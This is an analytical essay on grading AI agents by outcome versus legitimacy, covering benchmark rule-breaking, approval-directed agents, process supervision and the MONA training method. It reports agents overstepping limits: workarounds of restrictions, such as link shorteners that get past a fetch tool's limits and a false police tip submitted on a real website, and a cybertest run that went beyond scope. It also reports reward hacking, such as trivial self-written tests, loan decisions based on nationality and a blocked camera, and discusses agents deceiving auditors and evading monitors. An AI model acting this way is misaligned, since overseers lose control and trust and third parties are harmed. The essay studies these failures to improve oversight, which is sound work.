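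The same task exposes a fault in τ-bench. The customer has a family emergency and wants to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow her to cancel or change. GPT-5 refused the cancellation, the change and the insurance, then found her a new flight for $186, which agents may book. She accepted, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a turn to book it. The agent got full marks because the database was unchanged. If it had booked the flight, it would have scored zero, because the benchmark's database check treats any change as an error. Yet it would still have met both of the benchmark's written conditions for the task, which are that the agent must not cancel the old booking or change it.

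In another conversation, a widower confirmed a new $771 booking, but the agent never got to make it, for the same reason. So some of the benchmark's successes are accidents, and some legitimate routes would count as failures. The gate inherits both faults, since it only removes successes and never restores a proper run that the benchmark has failed. GPT-5's run with the family emergency also included a real violation, because the agent transferred the customer to a person after she had refused a transfer with the words "under no circumstances".

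Not all of these checks would work in a live monitor. When an agent writes "I have cancelled your flight", a monitor can compare the claim with the log before the message goes out. It can't yet check "I will cancel your flight", because that depends on what the agent does next. Execution consistency covers both kinds of statement, so it is a legitimacy score for claims about past actions but needs hindsight for promises.

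### Serious violations and formalities

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found an even higher share of rule-breaking in successful runs. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract explicit rules from the agent's instructions instead of relying on a hand-written list of checks. In the airline example, it extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps. AgentPex then scores each conversation against the extracted rules from 0 to 100. The researchers applied it to 424 conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom company. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from spring 2025.

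Of 58 Claude conversations with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. But in 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex counted for Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. This made no difference to anyone in most of these conversations, and Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 broke any other rule.

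Whether the rule is a formality depends on why it exists. If the software shows the text before the tool has responded, a customer could read that their flight is cancelled moments before the cancellation fails. Writing the text early does no harm if the software holds it back until the tool responds.

The arithmetic rule is a better example of a rule that looks pointless in a single case. Claude skipped the required calculator 11 times, once when it correctly wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. An expected-success score would not penalize that step. But in the τ-bench runs, Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the tool outputs implied $542. Requiring a calculator for every sum prevents such errors without anyone having to predict which sums will go wrong.

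o4-mini committed a serious violation seven times in 140 conversations by changing a customer's account without first verifying their identity. The other two models never did this. Yet o4-mini had the highest overall compliance score of the three, 62.9 against 57.6 for Claude, and by far the highest score for following the required order of steps, 80.6 against 59.2. It never mixed text with tool calls, which affected its score more than the missing identity checks did. An airline that chose its agent by overall score would have picked o4-mini despite those missing checks.

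AgentPex marks agents down for some things that aren't violations. A language model also writes a predicted plan for each task, and the agent loses points for departing from it. In one conversation, Claude cancelled two duplicate flights as the customer had asked, and AgentPex marked it down for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. Checking would have been prudent, since tool calls can fail silently, but the requirement came from the predicted plan. An agent that did the job in another sound way would lose points for departing from the plan, just as a solver loses points for using a different method from the one a rubric expects.

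Sharma and colleagues checked small samples from the rest of the pipeline by hand. None of the 13 flagged violations was a false alarm. Nine of ten extracted rules matched the instructions, and the tenth was missing a condition. They also acknowledge that one instruction can end up in two lists of rules, in which case the agent is penalized twice for one mistake.

### Working around a restriction

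Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives some reason to doubt that more recent models behave better when the systems are real than agents do in benchmarks, where they can't hurt anyone. It groups the cases into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got at data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, the model had run into a restriction and found a way around it instead of stopping.

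*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the form was an invented tip to the police. Some of the other websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the summer's break-ins.

A workaround is the clearest case of a step that scores well on expected success and badly on legitimacy. When a page sits behind a fee that the agent can't pay, using the proper route or stopping to report the problem scores zero on expected success, while any trick that could reach the data scores higher. A grader that scores only results would therefore reward the workaround, although this doesn't establish that training on outcomes caused the behaviour.

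The two kinds of monitor would also differ in how well they handle these cases. A monitor that forecasts harm has little reason to block a short link to a public web page, because the link does hardly any harm. A permission check would catch the link only by following it, because a short link can comply with the wording of a restriction and still lead to the page the restriction was meant to exclude. In the police tip case, the public form accepts entries from anyone, so the website's own controls would not stop an agent. The monitor would need either a rule against submitting false information to real organisations or a forecast that someone might act on it.

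The October report describes cases but gives no rate. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, provides one. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Ordinary users don't ask for cyberattacks with the safeguards off, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use.

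When Anthropic simulated the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would do outside a simulation.

### Severity, gaps in the rules and false alarms

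A gate that fails a conversation equally for one clumsy sentence about luggage and for a skipped identity check is too crude for choosing between agents. Cao and colleagues accept this criticism and suggest weighting violations by operational risk. But it is hard to choose the weights without letting the outcome influence them. Under AgentPex's instructions for judging output rules, for example, a violation is severe if it affects the final result and at most moderate if the result is correct. By that standard, changing a flight for an unidentified caller who turns out to be the passenger is at most a moderate violation. AgentPex's instructions for rules about the order of steps are better, because a violation is severe if the forbidden tool call went through, whoever the caller was.

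A developer can avoid the problem by estimating the harm once for each rule, when writing it. Serving callers without identification is dangerous on average, so breaking that rule always counts as severe, while mixing text with a tool call always counts as minor. Each rule's severity still depends on a forecast, but no agent or monitor can excuse a violation by arguing that a particular caller is probably genuine. As a result, the monitor will sometimes treat a harmless step as a serious violation.

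Gaps in the rules are harder to handle than weights. Where a company has no formal rules, Procedure-Aware Evaluation uses the agent's instructions as the standard, and it can't detect breaches of unwritten norms that experts follow. The hacking tests lacked even a list of permitted targets. For a narrow and dangerous class of actions, such as connecting to outside systems or deleting records, a developer can forbid whatever the rules don't mention. In customer service, the same default would stop an agent from answering any question the airline hadn't thought of, so a forecast of harm is a sensible fallback there for steps no rule covers.

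Rules can also conflict. If a company requires an agent to transfer certain requests to a person and the customer refuses the transfer, one of the six checks in the gate fails whatever the agent does. Sharma and colleagues want developers to mark which instructions are mandatory and which are advisory. That would settle many such conflicts in advance and show which violations a monitor should block.

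A judge's errors matter more in live monitoring than on a benchmark, because violations are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose one action in 10,000 is improper, and a monitor catches 95% of improper actions and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. Only about one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. The judge in Procedure-Aware Evaluation was correct on 95% of the airline conversations it flagged, but between a quarter and three-quarters of the successes it judged were corrupt.

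When Anthropic searched for further break-ins, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access.

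A two-stage search like this suits an audit. So does AgentPex, which takes about 139 seconds and two cents per conversation. That is cheap enough for an overnight review but far too slow to run before every tool call. A live monitor needs a fast check for the few actions that can't be undone, and it can leave formalities to the later audit. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who get an alert for every stylistic slip will suffer from alert fatigue and may miss the serious alerts. A person who has to approve an agent's blocked actions one by one faces the same risk.

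## What an overseer's approval measures

If a person rates an agent's proposed actions one by one, the agent could simply aim for the highest rating. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in the 2010s and called such systems approval-directed agents. Before each step, the agent estimates what rating its overseer would give every available action after considering it at length, for instance for a few hours. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

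$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{rating}(h_t, a)\right],$$

where $h_t$ is the record of the task so far. An agent that pursues a goal instead takes the action with the best expected result, whatever anyone would think of it:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid h_t, a\right].$$

A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, even if every human expert would call it a blunder, while an approval-directed program plays the move its overseer would think best after studying the position. The approval-directed program's move has to look good to both the program and the overseer, so it plays no better than the weaker of the two.

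In one of Christiano's more concrete versions, the overseer scores a small random share of the agent's choices from −1 to 1, and the agent carries out the rest without asking. The agent learns to choose every action as if the overseer were about to review it. Each rating applies only to the action being rated, so the agent gains nothing by flattering the overseer to get better ratings later.

Christiano accepts the loss of strength because he expects mistakes to do less damage. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since correction would keep it from reaching the goal. If an agent is instead guided by the approval of a bored overseer who rates carelessly, it acts carelessly, and someone will probably notice. The overseer also judges only the next action, which is much easier than judging the whole future a powerful agent might bring about. As the agent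 improves, the overseer can get help from AI assistants.

### From approval to process supervision

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, applied similar thinking to the design of whole systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Their "process-based" system divides a long task into short ones that people understand, and people demonstrate or rate the work on each. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, the system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. The user would trust the answer because each stage was sound. Engineers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood.

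Ought gives two reasons for preferring this. Many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades, don't produce results in time to learn from them. And a capable system trained on results may eventually find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job, for example by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has a narrower version, which the researcher Steven Byrnes reconstructed in detail after a long exchange with him. It doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI thinks. The AI may reason for five hours without internet access or contact with people, then propose a step such as sending an email. The system usually sends the email, but occasionally it pauses and an auditor rates the proposal without carrying it out. Training on that rating adjusts only the reasoning since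 the previous step, so nothing that happens after the email can affect what the AI learns. Researchers now also call this approach MONA.

In Byrnes's account, an AI might occasionally do something slightly manipulative that nobody notices and that improves its results. Training on those results would strengthen the habit a little each time, until the AI manipulated people skilfully and often. Auditing unexecuted proposals prevents this because the improved results never enter the training signal.

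### Three things a rating can express

An overseer who approves a step might mean that it worked, that it will probably work, or that it is an acceptable thing to do. The table applies these meanings to the booking agent, using the original success rates of 90% when it skips the identity check and 60% when it asks.

| Meaning of the rating | What the overseer relies on | Skipping the check | Asking |
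|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success | What happened after the step, or in simulated continuations | 0.9 on average | 0.6 on average |
| Forecast success | The overseer's own expectations before the step | 0.9 if well informed | 0.6 if well informed |
| Acceptability | The airline's rules and what the agent knew | 0 | 1 |

In the proposals, approval doesn't depend on observed success, but it's unclear whether it measures expected success or acceptability. Christiano advises overseers to rate actions higher when they expect better consequences, which makes approval a forecast. But he also expects even a weak agent to learn that people disapprove of actions that take control away from them, and people might disapprove of such an action even if they expected it to help. Ought describes a business adviser that imitates actions that "look good to a human supervisor in foresight". Karnofsky's auditor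 asks how reasonable a step looks. Both "good" and "reasonable" could mean either useful or acceptable.

An overseer may therefore approve an improper step because it looks useful. For example, a manager who wants shorter calls might see that the agent is about to open a booking without asking for identification, and approve because it saves a minute. If the manager forecasts accurately, the ratings are the same as those from rollouts, and the agent learns to skip the check even though the manager rated each step before seeing its outcome.

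The choice between grading by results and grading by approval matters a lot when a step works for a reason the overseer couldn't have foreseen. Say a malformed message happens to make the airline's software record every request as completed. Training on results would reinforce such messages, but an overseer who had to approve one in advance would see only gibberish.

Real overseers probably mix forecasts with judgements of acceptability. If a rating gives weight $w$ to the forecast and $1-w$ to acceptability, skipping the check scores $0.9w$ and asking scores $0.6w + (1-w)$, so the agent skips the check whenever $w$ is above about 0.77. The same threshold applies if some reviewers rate only by forecast and the rest only by acceptability. Because the agent maximises the expected rating, it skips the check if more than about 77% of reviewers rate by forecast.

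Deleting everything after a step is a good test for hindsight, but it can't separate a forecast from a judgement of acceptability, since neither uses later events. To tell them apart, a developer could change what the overseer expects, for example by mentioning that the agent now keeps a note of the customer's date, which raises its success rate after asking from 60% to 96%. If the ratings change, they are at least partly forecasts.

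In another of Christiano's examples, the overseer knows more than the agent. The agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is really best and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has one of 0.01, so the agent drives across. The overseer could fix this by making ratings reflect the stakes. If stopping at a sound bridge gets 0.995 and driving onto a collapsing one gets 0, the agent stops. Or the overseer could give a low rating to crossing any bridge that the agent doesn't know to be safe, even if the bridge holds. Unlike the first fix, this rule doesn't depend on choosing numbers that correctly reflect the stakes.

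### What people compare when they state a preference

Much of the evidence on what ratings mean comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two stretches of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain their choices. The algorithm has to assume something about what people compare. Most algorithms assume that people add up the rewards within each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far a stretch $\sigma$ falls short of the best possible decisions:

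$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t} A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

The stars mean that an ideal policy takes over after each step. Suppose a lottery ticket costs \$2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning \$1,000. Buying it loses \$1 on average, so the regret is \$1 whether or not the ticket wins. Someone who added up rewards would rate a winning purchase at \$998 and prefer it to keeping the \$2.

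The researchers tested both assumptions on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared routes for a delivery van on a grid. The regret model assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the sum-of-rewards model and 50% for guessing. The advantage is small, but it also appeared when the researchers trained on the choices. With few choices to learn from, the regret model more often produced a van that drove nearly perfectly.

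The experiment shows that people care about where a route leaves the van as well as the rewards along the way. But the van's moves involved no chance, so a good decision always led to a good position, and the experiment can't show which of the two people were judging. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, depending on their training and how they are asked.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the wording of the question affects people's choices. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards the sum of rewards. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had an even smaller effect, which could have been chance. It also had no significant effect in a version where tunnels sent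 the van to a random exit. In that version, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" made choices fit regret significantly better, although the researchers had meant it to draw attention to where the van ended up.

Training people to calculate regret worked when they then rated the same kind of task, but not when they rated a new kind. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the untrained control group's ratings were already fairly close to regret. With only nine or ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Still, a developer can't assume that one line of instructions will determine what the ratings mean. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms in a system they believed they were teaching. Such annotators factor acceptability into their ratings even if nobody has asked them to.

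If people's choices reflect regret, an algorithm that assumes they reflect summed rewards will learn each action's advantage and treat it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does no harm if the best action in every state has a learned advantage of exactly 0. No sequence of steps can then total more than 0, and the best policies reach 0 by taking a best action at every step.

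Learned scores contain errors, though. If the scores around some loop add up to more than 0, an agent that collects them as rewards earns the most by repeating the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent tries to finish, even in tasks where it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared this agent with one that took the top-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the highest loop total predicted which did better in 73 of them.

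An approval-directed agent avoids this problem because it never adds ratings up. Knox and colleagues note that the usual fine-tuning of chatbots is similar, since it trains each reply for its own rating and ignores later turns. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the rating is a reward, but it makes sense if the rating is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for the future.

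Such a rating still does not measure whether a step is acceptable. In the booking case, skipping the check has a regret of 0 and asking has a regret of 0.3, so a rater who cares only about completed bookings will call skipping the better decision. Asking has the lower regret only if the rater's idea of success includes keeping the rule. A rater can therefore consistently judge decisions rather than results and still approve of breaking the rules.

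### Judging the same decision by its result

Raters who know how a step turned out often find the outcome hard to ignore. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the risk was the same. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

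Afterwards, the researchers asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher.

This experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of a case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and also found that results affect ratings.

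A rater could suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take \$200 or an 80% chance of \$300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the safe \$200 lower if he would have won the gamble (9.3) than if he would have lost it (15.1).

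People could judge a decision-maker by results even when they had good reason to judge the other way. In another experiment, students read about a classmate who drew cards from two decks and won \$20 for each red card. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, while the mystery deck had an unknown share. The classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A red card from the mystery deck suggests that it contains many red cards, so switching makes sense only after a black card. When the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose on their behalf and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less willing, although this classmate had made the better decision.

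Results are sometimes legitimate evidence of how good a decision was. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result makes it more likely that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Someone who sees many similar decisions can also learn from their results how likely each outcome is. In these experiments, however, the judges had all the information that the decision-maker had. An overseer with the full log of an agent's work is in much the same position, unless the agent knows something that isn't in the log.

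It is therefore better to have overseers rate a step's acceptability before it runs, or to hide what followed from them, as Karnofsky's audits do. Rating early may not be enough, because expecting an outcome could affect the judgement much as knowing it does. Baron and Hershey found some evidence that people pay more attention to the arguments against operating when they know the patient died. An overseer who confidently expects a step to succeed might pay more attention to the arguments for it and less to the rule it breaks. Baron and Hershey's experiments didn't test this, but a developer could guard against it by asking whether a step is allowed before asking whether it will help.

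### Objections and replies

Critics of approval-based training point out that overseers learn what to approve from experience, so observed success can still influence training indirectly. Suppose a company has an imperfect detector of attacks on its network and tries many defences. One of them only interferes with the detector, so fewer attacks are reported. The overseer concludes that this defence works and approves more like it. The agent then learns to defeat the detector, even though no result entered the training signal directly.

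A human who ran the network alone could make the same mistake, so approval is no worse than ordinary management in this respect. It may be better if the overseer requires an explanation of why a defence works before approving it. Still, the less the overseer understands, the more their forecasts depend on past results. Ratings of acceptability depend less on past results, because experience affects them mainly when someone writes or revises the rules.

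The overseer may also fail to understand a step. Training on ratings teaches an agent to write proposals that look better than they are. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to become more elaborate and eventually manipulative, or even false where auditors can't check them. A capable agent can also search for the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the overseer would wrongly give top marks to one in 1,000 improper actions. An agent that considers a single action will rarely find one of these, but an agent that compares 1,000 independent candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

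Byrnes does agree with Karnofsky that deceiving an auditor about one proposal is much less dangerous than manipulating people into helping an AI escape. Christiano's remedy is to train a second model to point out faults in the agent's proposals and to let the overseer consult other AI assistants. He dropped an earlier safeguard, in which a slightly weaker model screened what the overseer read, because the stronger models could implicitly communicate with the weaker one. Critics and assistants will be enough only if finding a fault stays easier than hiding one. The overseer can also reject any step that remains unclear, though this rules out some useful ones.

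A harder problem is that an agent trained to predict approval might still develop goals of its own. In Karnofsky's version, the AI may think for hours before each proposal, and good proposals require planning. Auditors care about the future, so an AI that forms expectations about the future will predict their ratings better. Byrnes argues that this could lead the AI to want certain futures. In familiar situations those wants would improve its ratings, so training wouldn't remove them. They might conflict with the overseer's wishes only in an unusual situation, where a single action could do irreversible harm before anyone intervened.

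Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than the danger of rewarding unintended results, and Byrnes agrees that approval addresses that danger. They disagree about how much of the risk remains. Christiano would like approval to cover the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so that if the agent starts thinking about how to find security flaws, an overseer could object before it exploits one. The overseer would need insight into that reasoning, which Karnofsky's version doesn't require.

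Christiano also thinks that an agent guided by predicted approval will avoid the worst actions because people's reactions to them are easy to predict. Only an absurdly bad model of people would predict that they approve of their own deaths. This argument is persuasive for gross harms, but predicted approval offers little protection where approval is uncertain, as when an agent skips an identity check and a busy manager might welcome it.

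Byrnes's main complaint is the loss of capability. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To train the AI to do this, an auditor has to recognise that this question helps while thousands of similar ones don't, and this might take as much work as designing the aeroplane. In another example, the AI says it is unsure of a rule and proposes to buy a \$225 laser safety standard. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is unsure or says so because it has learned that auditors like this reason. Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could do anything significant, though he warns that his argument may not apply to language models.

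Ought concedes that training a whole system on one measure of success will almost always produce a better score on that measure, and that the history of machine learning supports this approach. It replies that many tasks have no such measure. Developers can't train on the results of a forecast several decades ahead, for example, so they lose nothing by supervising the process instead.

Asking the overseer for forecasts causes most of the loss of capability. An overseer needs deep knowledge of the project to tell whether the question to the bolt supplier will help, but very little to tell whether the agent may contact suppliers or spend \$225. A developer could therefore ask the overseer only about acceptability and use an outcome reward for success, combining the two with a gate or a penalty. The agent could then find good steps that the overseer would never have thought of. But training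 would also reinforce any improper step that works and that the overseer fails to recognise as improper, including steps nobody would have approved as useful in advance.

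## Training on approval one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the reward that follows it. If an agent prepares early for a high score later, training strengthens the preparation, even if no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on the step's immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how much the step should help later. Approval-directed agents follow the same idea, but MONA is a training method that researchers can compare with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

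Suppose the airline checks each finished booking against the agent's own note of what the customer wanted. A precise note helps catch later mistakes, but almost any booking satisfies a vague one. In this example, with invented figures, an overseer who reads only the note scores a precise note 1 and a vague one 0.9. The booking then passes the check 60% of the time after a precise note and 95% after a vague one. If a pass earns 1, the average total over both steps is 1.6 for a precise note and 1.85 for a vague one, so ordinary training favours vague notes. MONA compares only the overseer's scores for the notes, so it favours precise ones.

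In general, an agent under ordinary training learns to choose

$$a_h = \arg\max_{a} \left( r(s_h, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=h+1}^{H} \gamma^{\,j-h}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA it learns to choose

$$a_h = \arg\max_{a} \left( r^I(s_h, a) + r^A(s_h, a) \right),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training gives it a reason to do so only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

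MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. The vague note and the careless booking are an example. Skipping the identity check is a single step, so MONA doesn't prevent it if the overseer simply forecasts success.

### Which later states the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the difference with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from an action to the states it affects and from those states to rewards. An agent has a control incentive over a state or reward if controlling it directly could help the agent do better. In the diagram, a path of arrows then runs from the action through that state or reward to a reward that training counts.

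Number the states so that action $a_i$ leads directly to state $s_i$, and let the last one be $s_T$. Theorem 3.1 of the paper then gives these incentives for an agent choosing $a_i$:

| Training | States it has an incentive to control | Rewards it has an incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $s_i, s_{i+1}, \ldots, s_T$ | $r_i, r_{i+1}, \ldots, r_T$ |
| MONA | $s_i$ only | $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ only |

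The proof follows the arrows. Under ordinary training, every later reward $r_j$ lies at the end of a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

Under MONA, training doesn't count those later rewards for this action, so only paths that end at the immediate reward or the approval matter.

The agent still has an incentive to control $r_i^A$, so it can gain by making a rater believe that a bad step will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that approval depends on nothing beyond $s_i$. If the overseer waits to see what happens before rating the step, the step can affect its approval through the later states, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

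The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent could still carry out the first half of a hack because it happens to look good on its own, or because the agent learned a habit of hacking in earlier training.

### Three tasks with the same feedback

In each of three tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for the same steps in ordinary training and MONA. The methods differed only in whether an earlier step also got credit for the rewards of later steps.

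For the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' ratings counted a tenth as much as the code's reward. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

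After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's code did sort the list. The MONA agent's measured reward was lower, but it did better on held-out tests that it hadn't written. The researchers ran each method ten times.

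The judge was applying something close to a legitimacy score, but its standard allowed trivial tests, even ten copies of the same one, because they are valid and correct. Requiring the tests to cover the problem would have fixed this, but MONA avoided the hack without anyone having to notice it.

The second task was to decide on loan applications without regard to nationality. The same model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor, also a language model, penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

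$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The MONA agent scored about that much, and the ordinary agent scored more. To find out why, the researchers changed the nationality on each application but kept everything else the same, including which decision was rewarded. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. Nationality was therefore affecting the ordinary agent's decisions, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both agents.

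In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so a proper route of 8 moves would earn 0.92, while a hack of 20 moves would earn 1.80. The researchers calculated approval as the expected return of a policy that only ever pushes in one box.

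An agent that looked one step ahead did the job properly, and agents that looked much further ahead blocked the camera. Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which an agent performed well without hacking. With no approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task.

They repeated the experiment with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA. MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that had started out always hacking, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

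Ordinary training doesn't always produce a multi-step hack. In a fourth task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn under ordinary training to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

### Approval from rollouts brings the hacking back

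MONA's approval is a forecast of success, and rollouts are a cheap way to get one. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. A frozen model $\mu$ read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary:

$$r^A(s_h, a) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a).$$

This is the Monte Carlo score used for mathematical steps, with a loan decision in place of a final answer. Training still adjusted each step separately, but the hacking returned. Changing the applicants' nationalities lowered the score, but not for the agent trained on approval from a language-model judge.

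The frozen model took no part in training, so the agent couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions. But the agent could still learn which summaries led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Those summaries received the most approval because they led to the decisions with the highest reward. The average reward can reach 1 when a summary fully conveys nationality, but at most 0.4 when it conveys nothing about it. With more rollouts, the estimate of this difference would only have been more precise.

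Ordinary training went through a similar stage. Farquhar and colleagues compared the agent's decisions with those of a frozen model that read the same summaries. Early in training, the frozen model earned nearly as much reward, so the hack needed little coordination between the agent's two steps. Later, the agent's decisions earned much more.

The approval in Camera Dropbox was also an expected-success score, but MONA worked there because of the policy that finishes the task. That policy pushes in one box and stops, so blocking the camera doesn't help it and earns no approval. The frozen loan model acted on whatever the summary conveyed. An expected-success score rewards the first half of a hack if the policy behind the score would carry out the second half, even unknowingly.

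The comparison is stronger evidence against rollouts than for judges. The judge in the loan task rated only whether a summary referred to nationality and did not forecast anything. It almost never found such a reference, so nearly all summaries got the same score and the agent had little to learn from at that step. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of this score, so that ordinary training rewarded references to nationality, and the results were much the same. MONA's summaries may have stayed neutral only because nothing pushed them to change. A judge who accurately forecast the loan decision might have given the same high marks as the rollouts.

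The experiment also does little to test legitimacy. That would require a judge to rate whether the summary treats the applicant fairly, perhaps by comparing summaries of the same application with different nationalities, and training that rewards the agent when the judge rates its summary as fair. The monitor enforced a much narrower rule, which even the agent whose decisions depended on nationality followed.

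Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. They rank six sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts whether the step will help if the agent carries on | Rejects steps whose use the overseer can't see |
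| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | The forecasters may foresee that a hack will pay without pointing out that it is a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Same as ordinary training |

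All six estimate whether a step will help, not whether it is permitted. But Farquhar and colleagues suggest elsewhere that AI approvers could look for epistemic virtues in a step, which would be closer to scoring its legitimacy.

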